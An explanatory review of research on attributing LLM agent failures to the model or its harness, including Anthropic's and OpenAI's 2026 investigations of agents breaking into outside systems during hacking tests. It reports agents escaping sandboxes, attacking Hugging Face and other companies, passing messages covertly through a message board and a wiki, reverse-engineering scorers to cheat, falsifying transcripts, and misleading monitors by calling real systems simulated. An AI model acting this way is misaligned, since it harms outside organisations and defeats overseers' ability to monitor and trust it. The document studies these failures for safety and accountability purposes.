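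Two of AgentRx's mistakes show how a true observation can lead to the wrong cause. In one, a database query failed because of a problem with the service's endpoint, but most of the violations concerned how the agent had written the query, which led the judge away from the infrastructure. In the other, an orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it hadn't. AgentRx instead attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agents near the end, at step 51. A reliability engineer at Anthropic has similarly criticized models that read logs for confusing correlation with cause. AgentRx's benchmark can't show how common the first kind of mistake is, because only about 8 of its 170 failures were caused by a system fault.

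Another approach is to train a model to attribute failures. The main obstacle is that labeling runs by hand is slow. The annotators for AgentRx needed 20 minutes or more per run. *AgenTracer* describes how to produce labels automatically by planting errors in runs and by replaying failed runs with changes. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on these labeled runs and reported that it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18% on Who&When. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce AgenTracer and three other methods, including Ge and colleagues' method of comparing repeated runs, but couldn't match the published scores.

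A trained model can also narrow down the steps a general model has to examine. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, which learns from successful runs what normal steps look like. It then gives a judge the most unusual fifth of a failed run's steps and any steps directly linked to them. This raised GPT-5's step accuracy on Who&When from 16.3% to 29.9%, and the average gain across six methods was 7.7 points. An unusual step isn't necessarily wrong, so the judge still has to decide which step caused the failure.

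DeFA maps how information moved through the run by linking each tool request to its result and each conclusion to the later steps that used it. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and spread, and has a model compare the candidates. In one run, agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. The browsing agent retrieved the right table at step 12, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 was five instead of six. DeFA followed the links back to step 16, which matched the human label.

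The links between suspects matter more than the list of suspects. When Deng and colleagues removed the links but kept the same suspects, step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Even with the links, step accuracy was only 17.2% on the longest runs (33 to 130 steps).

The table compares methods on Who&When. CORRECT is an earlier attribution method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues combined with DuoTrace.

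| Method | Judging model | Component | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | GPT-4o | 51–54% | 13–14% |
| Direct prompt | GPT-5 | 45% | 16% |
| AgenTracer | Its own 8B model | 64% | 32% |
| AgentRx | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max | 50–60% | 36–40% |
| Direct prompt, on about half the runs | GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | 60–71% | 38–47% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max | 69–72% | 49–53% |
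| CORRECT with DuoTrace | Qwen3.5-plus | 72% | 50% |

Much of the progress since 2025 may come from better models rather than better methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the direct-prompt scores for the newest models, which the table combines across short and long runs. These models came close to DeFA with no special method, but they may have seen Who&When in training, because it has been public since 2025. On the long runs, the best of them, Opus 4.8, found the right step 39% of the time. The percentages imply that there were only 28 long runs, so each run changes the score by almost four points.

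Exact accuracy can also understate a method's usefulness. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the whole log at once, it found the exact step in 14.7% of runs but came within three steps in 72.8%, slightly more often than DeFA did with the same model. That is good enough for a developer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway, but not for a program that acts on the answer.

### What models encode but do not report

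Zheng and colleagues also tested whether they could find the faulty step from a model's internal activations when the model's answer was wrong. They ran failed logs through seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the end of each step. They then used labeled examples to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores each step as faulty or not. With the largest model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the faulty step in 48% of the short runs, compared with 14% for the best of three prompts. On the long runs, the figures were 29% and 7%.

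The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. But the probe had an advantage over the prompted model because it was trained on labeled failures from the same benchmark, so it might have partly learned which kinds of steps annotators tend to label. Their second experiment is more convincing because the model itself gave the better answers. They found attention heads (small parts of the network that select which earlier text to use) that tended to focus on the faulty step, and used the step those heads selected to adjust other heads that influence the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on short runs from 14% to 30%, though finding the right heads also required labeled examples.

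The technique requires access to the weights. Zheng and colleagues also argue that larger models don't consistently do better at this task, which is true among the small open models they tested. On the long runs, however, the weakest of the new commercial models scored 25%, while no small model scored above 11% with the same kind of prompt.

### Faults planted outside the model

Planting a fault gives researchers a known cause to compare with the diagnosis. *Who&When Pro* (2026) does this 12,326 times, each time replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and then introducing a mistake. These mistakes seem easier to find than natural ones. On 300 of the text runs, Deng and colleagues found that three models reading the whole log located the exact step 68–72% of the time, compared with 15–18% for the same models on Who&When. DeFA reached 76–80%.

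Faults in the software around the model are harder to attribute. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaosBench by planting ten kinds of fault in five multi-agent applications. The faults included slow tools, altered tool results and tasks sent to the wrong agent. All the agents used Qwen3.5-9B at temperature zero. The researchers ran each input with and without each fault to check that the fault had left a sign in the log, producing 250 faulty runs and 25 normal ones.

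They then tested how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters could diagnose the faults. DeepSeek did best, naming the right fault in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It found the right location in 31% and got both right in 22%. The next table shows how often DeepSeek included the right fault among its top three guesses.

| Planted fault | Sign in the log | Found, out of 25 |
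|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | Error status | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | Timeout error | 23 |
| Tool responds 15 seconds late | Long duration | 11 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | Unexpected recipient | 10 |
| Another agent responds 15 seconds late | Long duration, often masked by normal variation | 7 |
| Tool's result is altered | Differs from the normal run | 4 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | Unexpected tool and result | 3 |
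| Agent repeats the same call | At least three identical calls | 2 |
| Guardrail allows a forbidden request | An ordinary "pass" | 1 |
| Oversized result fills the context | Much larger output than normal | 0 |

DeepSeek did well when the log contained an explicit error and badly when the diagnosis required knowledge of what should have happened. Nothing in the log distinguishes a false "pass" from a real one, so an investigator needs the policy and the original request. Repeated calls are visible in the log, which listed how many times each one occurred. A short script that counts identical calls would probably find nearly all of them, although the researchers left such rule-based checks for later work.

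Giving a model the log of a normal run with the same input helped it detect some of the silent faults. For Qwen3-14B, it raised detection of oversized results by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. It didn't help with the guardrail, and it made altered results slightly harder to detect. This is another reason to keep logs of some successful runs, though in production there may not be one with the same input.

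A commercial model's diagnosis can also change from one run to the next. When Zhang, Li and colleagues repeated the test on DeepSeek at temperature zero, its first choice changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Comparing answers from several runs would at least show which diagnoses are close to guesses.

AgentChaosBench comes closer than TraceElephant to separating a model's mistakes from faults around it, but it doesn't test that distinction, because every planted fault lies outside the model's reasoning and "the model made a mistake" isn't a possible answer. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* goes further in diagnosing the harness, with a system called HarnessFix. The system links each step of a run to the parts of the harness that shaped it, such as a tool definition or the code that manages context. It then assigns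 the failure to a step and a harness part, and groups repeated diagnoses into a list of flaws to repair. Because HarnessFix is designed to find repairs to the harness, it is better suited to choosing between harness faults than to deciding whether the harness was at fault.

### When logs overturned a verdict on the model

Benchmark scores also involve attribution, because readers usually blame the model for a failed task. Kirgis and colleagues tested this assumption on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer under a written company policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially ones where stronger models did relatively worse. They then had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the logs, and checked each task by hand.

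Half of the benchmark's 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer broke the policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one task, for example, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. The main score estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task in all five of five attempts. Across 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The published score had therefore understated the models' ability by nearly half.

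Removing the hardest tasks from any test raises the average score, so this result depends on whether the 25 tasks really were faulty. An independent review by researchers at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among those 25. The faults were in the benchmark, not the harness, but the failures they caused would all have counted against the models in a table of scores.

Harness faults can distort scores in the same way. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models through shared agent benchmarks, found the conflict over abstaining described earlier, in which the harness's prompt encouraged the agent to return as much context as possible. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a case in which the research group Transluce improved results on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

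Models that attribute failures from logs tend to blame the task for failures the agent caused. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the airline tasks as faulty and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. They caught nearly all of the 25 that people confirmed, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports the same bias in weaker models on software tasks. Its system, AutoTriage, decides whether the agent or the task was at fault, and can let the judging model run code and tests in a sandbox. With GPT-5.2 Codex, its agreement with human labels reached 0.833 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.929 between human annotators. Choosing between two broad causes, when the model can test each one, seems much easier than finding the step that caused a failure among thirty.

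Logs can also reveal faults in a model that its overall score doesn't show. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often each agent gave in on 13 of the sound airline tasks in which the customer pushes for an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant a refund, credit or upgrade that the policy didn't allow.

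## How do laboratories review incidents in which an agent did harm?

Kirgis and colleagues found that faulty tests had made models look worse than they were. In 2026 Anthropic, by contrast, had to correct an account that put too little blame on its models. On July 30 it reported that its models had broken into three organizations' systems, and mainly blamed a badly configured test. By September 10, after rerunning the incidents with altered transcripts, it had concluded that the models were also at fault. OpenAI was reviewing a larger attack by its own agents during the same weeks.

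### Four break-ins during safety tests

Anthropic's incidents all happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The company runs these exercises to measure a model's hacking ability before release, without the safeguards that stop customers from using Claude this way. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. According to Anthropic, every prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, and none listed the systems it was allowed to attack. In fact, a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open.

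Something else in each exercise also drew the model toward outside systems.

| Model | What drew it outside | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It had cut off its own target by accident, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took over a third party's machine and read one person's personal information |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Copied user records and deleted an account |
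| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped |
| Mythos 5 | A fictional document referred to a real public software registry | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed |

### Searching the transcripts

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that Anthropic began on July 23 because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own on July 21. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day the review began. By July 24 it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 hadn't noticed anything, so a review that waited for complaints would probably have missed both.

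The search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January. Anthropic had used an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the transcripts in August while gathering files for METR, an independent evaluation organization.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including other evaluations, training runs and sub-agent logs. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

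Finding the four known cases again is a useful but weak check. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The first scan would also miss harm that left no trace of internet access, such as damage inside a company's own network.

The reasoning in a transcript can also mislead a model that reads it. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. A search would therefore work better if it read each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

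### Testing the first verdict

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The models had been told to attack and wrongly told that they were offline, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognized a real company.

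This verdict relied heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when told the answer was a private note.

To test the verdict, Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system. It showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only three results (1%), so it was able to recognize real systems but didn't use that ability in that context.

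Anthropic then cut the transcripts just before a harmful action, changed some of the text, and let the model continue many times.

| Model | Text added to the transcript | Runs that acted against outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real system, such as security certificates | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated one |
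| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

The second row is the strongest evidence against the July verdict. With the added signs of realism, Mythos 5 said that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. If a false belief had been causing the attacks, they should have become rarer, but they continued at about the same rate. Opus 4.7 needs a different explanation. It had recognized that the company was real and assumed that it had permission, so it responded strongly to evidence about permission but not to evidence of realism.

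The internal research model's decision to stop was mostly luck, although the single transcript had made it look like a trait of the newest model. When Anthropic reran the transcript from that point, for up to ten actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs.

These reruns have weaknesses. The model starts with a long history of its own harmful actions, which may encourage it to continue. Another Claude model simulated the tool results in the longer reruns, and models graded the outcomes. Anthropic therefore trusts the differences between versions of a transcript more than any single rate.

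Anthropic trusts its readings of the models' internal activations less. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, a tool that translates activations into text described a real environment. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, so Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

### What a different setup would have prevented

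Some reruns changed the instructions instead of the evidence, and their results suggest that the harness contributed to the incidents. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model gave up within four turns every time from the point where it lost its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its incident, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's evaluation harness prevented it.

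A reminder about scope also worked, but only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder came last in its prompt, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. Compaction also seems to have mattered. After the harness first compacted the Mythos 5 transcript, the model almost never acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems. After the second compaction, the rate jumped to about 40%. Anthropic doesn't explain the jump, and it would be worth comparing what the two summaries included about the internet.

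Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The models interpreted evidence in a way that let them carry on, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The September assessment calls the configuration error the proximate cause and the models' behavior a second failure, which pre-release testing had not revealed.

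The joint verdict fits the evidence better than the July one. A sealed network would have prevented all four incidents, and so would a model that stopped to check whose systems it was attacking. The network is much easier to fix, but fixing only the network would leave the models' behavior unchanged the next time somebody misconfigures an environment.

### The same scenario with other models

If the models were partly at fault, different models should behave differently in the same situation. Anthropic gave nine models the transcripts up to the point of decision and sampled one step. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, the newer Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 100%. But on the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always went ahead, so a ranking based on one transcript would have been misleading.

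In these tests each model was continuing work that another model had begun, so Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that models could attempt from the start. The exercise had no solution within the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the AI auditor running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behavior. In every harmful run the model treated at least part of the situation as fake, which in this exercise it was.

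Anthropic also looked for a cause in its training decisions, which no transcript of the incident could have shown. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and the alignment tests showed only a small difference. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake, but it found no single root cause.

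### OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped OpenAI's isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages on a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led responders to the same board, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A server failure on July 4 led to a security investigation, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response didn't know how significant the messages were.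 The tests resumed on July 7, and the break-in happened four days later.

Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents by comparing records, after neither company had made the connection from its own logs alone. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on July 19, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

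To find the causes, OpenAI examined security alerts, network records, the saved storage of the compromised server, and the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of training and evaluation runs. Its technical report covers security and alignment in separate chapters. In the security chapter, OpenAI concludes that the protections weren't independent enough, so agents that got past one could reach others. On alignment, OpenAI identified four patterns: cheating to earn a reward, persisting on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorization, and adopting other agents' goals.

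The test contributed to the persistence. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. This supports OpenAI's view that impossible tasks pushed the agents toward cheating, although hard tasks would also give agents more time to find the board.

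OpenAI also tested the harness by running a version of the exercise with the harness and system prompt from Codex in place of the simpler prompts it uses for research models. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack outside systems could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI discusses this in its alignment chapter, although the comparison changed the harness and prompt rather than the model. Because both changed together, the comparison can't show which one helped.

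How training contributed is less certain. OpenAI reviewed old runs and found that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that some of these attempts had earned rewards. The rewards are a plausible cause, but the evidence is only a correlation. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to include ablations of the training data. Anthropic's comparison of differently trained versions of Mythos 5 is close to such a test.

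### What outside reviewers found missing

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It mostly covers July 7 to 13 and does not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The data lacked a small part of the agents' communication, and the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

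METR and OpenAI reached different conclusions about motive. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive for the attack.

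The agents also tried to falsify the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated misrepresented some of the agent's actions, for example by showing a different command from the one that ran, though the falsified parts were small. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, so METR and OpenAI may have examined different records. The safest evidence for an investigator is a command log that the sandbox writes and the agent can't alter.

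Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's technical report left out the prompt it had given the agents. Without the prompt, readers can't tell whether the agents ignored a limit or never received one. Anthropic, by contrast, reported what it had written about the internet in its prompts, disclosed that they set no scope, and released the Mythos 5 transcript. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's account, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

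### The two reviews step by step

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Another company's disclosure | An internal security alert, after the victim had announced a break-in |
| Preservation of evidence | Used transcripts it had already saved | Saved the compromised server's storage before rebuilding it; later moved the research model's weights to restricted storage |
| Search for similar cases | 141,006 runs, then about 481 million transcripts | Automated review of reasoning and actions in millions of runs |
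| Rerun | Edited transcripts, other models and simulated exercises | The test with a production harness and prompt; an automated safety reviewer applied to old runs |
| Verdict | Mainly operational in July, then operational and alignment | Security and alignment |
| First publication | Six days after finding the incidents | One day after linking its agents to the break-in |
| Full account | By September 10 | August 26 |

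Both companies published before they understood the models' behavior. Publishing early let other laboratories check their own systems quickly, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. But early conclusions may be wrong, as Anthropic's was. Anthropic's September assessment also needed corrections, because it stated that the internal research model got into several neighboring systems when the model had tried several and entered one.

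Saving the weights is as important as saving the logs, because nobody can rerun the model without the weights. An investigator also has to preserve evidence before making repairs. OpenAI erased the live message board when it rebuilt the server in early July, so investigators could learn what agents had written there only from the saved storage.

### Which cases become public

How OpenAI classifies a case has affected whether the public hears about it. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the agents used the mostly inactive site as a private message board for about two months. CTech, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

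According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, which has an established process for response and disclosure. It had regarded the wiki incident as another example of misaligned behavior already described in its research, and it said the industry has no standard for reporting such cases. It also acknowledged that distinguishing the two kinds of case was becoming harder.

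Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face attack, he and a colleague asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. Fortune reports that a New York legislator saw the episode as a possible argument for mandatory reporting.

METR notes that the public material on an incident often contains very little information, which makes the incident's severity harder to grade. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on new models and three from an OpenAI blog post.

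### Naming the requirement that failed

A verification engineer who has spent decades testing chips and self-driving cars raised a different objection to OpenAI's reporting, about a case it published on July 20, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had told a long-running internal model to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model got around a restriction to submit its results there.

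OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, has rules for this situation. An explicit instruction from the person or company in charge outranks instructions found in the task, and a model should ask before taking an action that it can't undo. The engineer objected that OpenAI's account never mentioned these rules. In safety engineering, a root-cause report should name the requirement that failed, so that others can ask why the existing tests didn't catch the problem. The engineer found 47 prompts in OpenAI's public Model Spec tests for the general rule about whose instructions come first, but none for the clause on authority that a user passes on implicitly. OpenAI says it also tests agents internally, so the real coverage may be better.

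The objection is harder to apply when no single step breaks a rule. In another example from the same report, OpenAI warned that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. The company paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safety system to consider where a series of actions is heading. A requirement covering that kind of failure would have to prohibit an outcome rather than an action.

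Anthropic's incidents had the opposite problem, because the prompts contained hardly any requirements that the models could break. "You do not have internet access" describes the environment and doesn't give an instruction. Since the statement was false, the clearest broken requirement was that the test environment should be sealed, which helps explain why the incidents were first judged to be operational failures. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each task is solvable, list what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If a model reaches the internet under that prompt, the transcript will show that it broke an explicit rule, even if the network was also misconfigured.

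## Can every failure be assigned to one side?

Anthropic eventually blamed both its test setup and its models for the break-ins. The bugs that Chen and colleagues studied also require both a particular model output and the harness's reaction to it, and the researchers call them "agent-reactive". Their July 2026 study covers Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI, another framework for building agents.

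The four projects had 32,373 issues. The researchers filtered out feature requests, bugs that never reached a model call and reports that few people had discussed. They read the remaining 3,037 by hand and found that 255 (8.4%) depended on a specific response from the model. The rest had other causes, such as network problems, so joint fault isn't a question for most bug reports. The share among all failures could be higher, because users can't report wrong results they don't notice.

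Of the 255 bugs, 108 were silent errors. Another 71 crashed the agent or left the session unusable, 34 produced an error message instead of an answer, 33 made the agent repeat the same action, and 9 made it hang.

When a model gives a tool an unexpected argument, the harness often determines whether the user sees a crash, a retry loop or a raw error message. LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 such cases, because it tends to pass on the underlying exception. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops. CrewAI displayed a raw error message in 5 of 7 cases.

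| What the model did | Bugs | Most common symptom | Harness fix merged | Developers named the model | No clear target | No developer took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | Silent error | 11 | 22 | 24 | 10 |
| Gave a tool an unexpected argument | 62 | Crash or retry loop | 22 | 5 | 28 | 7 |
| Wrote in a format the parser didn't expect | 49 | Crash | 18 | 5 | 17 | 9 |
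| Took a valid action that the harness couldn't handle | 23 | Crash | 2 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Made a false claim about what it had done or found | 20 | Silent error | 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Returned an empty response | 12 | Error message | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Overfilled the context | 11 | Crash | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Used a tool or argument name that doesn't exist | 11 | Crash | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **255** | **Silent error** | **62 (24%)** | **39 (15%)** | **116 (46%)** | **38 (15%)** |

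Developers blamed the model for a third of the bugs where it ignored an instruction, but for only 8% of those with an unexpected argument. A harness can check an argument before it runs a tool, but it usually can't detect whether a fluent answer followed an instruction. Developers' verdicts therefore probably depend partly on what they know how to fix. When developers merged a harness fix and also blamed the model, the study counted only the fix, so the 24% doesn't measure how often the harness was at fault.

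### What OpenAI changed after two reports

In Codex issue 5957, discussed earlier, the agent forgot its own edits after compaction. A better summary would probably have prevented this, but so would a model that inspected the files before making a new plan. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery*, suggests that the model could have done so. It reports the same kind of lapse, after which Codex worked out the true state of the task when told to review its earlier work and the current files. The user wanted the harness to start that review automatically.

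OpenAI later changed the model. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* describes the company's first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. This training matters because a session can lose information each time it is compacted, and SyFI TraceLab found that Codex sessions with any compaction were compacted about four times on average.

In issue 5807, Codex overwrote a user's changes, and an OpenAI developer wanted to fix the model rather than have the harness check file versions. A version check stops an agent from writing over edits it hasn't read, but it can't stop an agent that reads the new version and then decides to undo the user's work. That may be why the developer thought the check wasn't enough.

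OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) confirms that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting changes, and rewarded it for leaving those changes alone. It also added instructions to the Codex harness so that the model would ask the user about conflicts. The card doesn't mention issue 5807, but it describes fixes for the same problem in both the model and the harness, whereas the developer's answer had named only the model.

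### Three rules, five bugs

The three earlier questions about blame can also serve as rules for assigning fault, with the contract between model and harness as the specification. Chen and colleagues don't apply these rules, but they describe their cases in enough detail for someone else to do so.

| Bug | Who broke the contract? | Whose change would have prevented it? | Whose repair is cheapest? |
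|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-CLI 3037: the shell dropped words from a valid commit message | Harness | Either | Harness |
| LangChain 1358: the model chatted instead of using the required format | Model | Mainly the model | The user's, by choosing another model |
| CrewAI 668: the model left out a required argument and the harness ran the tool anyway | Both | Either | Harness |
| Codex 5957: compaction lost the agent's edits | Unclear | Either | Harness |
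| Codex 10828: the model promised to keep working, but its turn had ended | Model | Either | Harness |

The rules conflict most clearly on the last bug. The agent told the user, "I'm continuing now..., and will return results only once complete." But its turn had ended, and it did no more work. The model broke the contract by making a false promise. A user suggested that the harness announce whenever a run stops unexpectedly, which would take much less work than retraining the model. The announcement wouldn't have finished the task, but the user would have known to restart it. The developer replied that there was little to do except improve the model. Either a more truthful model or a harness that detected the unfinished work could have prevented the long wait, so the prevention rule doesn't settle the disagreement.

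The contract rule works well for Gemini-CLI, where the model supplied a valid string and the harness damaged it. It is less useful for LangChain issue 1358, the most discussed bug in the study. LangChain's parser expected labels such as `Thought:` and `Action:`, but the user had connected a small model, flan-t5-xl, which returned "Assistant, how can I help you today?" The model broke the contract, but LangChain had set that contract and let users connect models that couldn't meet it.

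The prevention rule can assign a failure to a part that worked correctly. The Gemini-CLI bug would not have occurred if the model had never used backticks, but backticks are allowed in commit messages. As with replays, a repair also has to do better than simply running the agent again. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) scores repairs against this baseline.

The easiest fix is usually in the harness, but not always. Retraining a model is expensive, but switching to another may take one line of configuration. In the LangChain case, a more tolerant parser could have avoided the crash, but it couldn't have extracted an action because the reply didn't contain one.

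### Why separate credits don't add up

Suppose a team tests two models with two harnesses and gets these failure rates:

| | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 10% | 8% |

The team starts with model A and harness X. Replacing either one alone lowers the failure rate by 30 points, but replacing both lowers it by only 32. Crediting each part with 30 points would give a total of 60, which is more than the original failure rate. Shah describes the same double-counting when a failure requires two bad steps in one run.

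A common solution is to average over the order of replacement. If the team replaces the model first, the model gets 30 points and the harness the remaining 2. In the other order, the harness gets 30 and the model 2. Each part's average is

$$\frac{30 + 2}{2} = 16,$$

and the two averages add up to 32. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

The equal split is a convention, because the experiment ties only 4 of the 32 points to a single part. Compared with the best pair, model A alone adds 2 points and harness X alone adds 2. The other 28 (40 − 10 − 10 + 8) appear only when A and X are used together. More runs would measure that number more precisely but wouldn't show how to divide it. Averaging halves it because it treats the two parts alike. A team could instead assign all 28 points to whichever part changed last, and its figures would also add up to 32.

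The same even split can also arise when neither repair helps much alone. Suppose the two mixed pairs failed 38% of the time instead of 10%. Replacing either part would then remove only 2 points, while replacing both would still remove 32. The average would again be 16 points each, although a single repair is nearly enough when the mixed pairs fail 10% of the time and nearly useless when they fail 38% of the time. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026), which tests two parts of a proposed repair singly and together, reports the interaction between them as a separate number. The four original failure rates are more useful to a repair team than the two averages.

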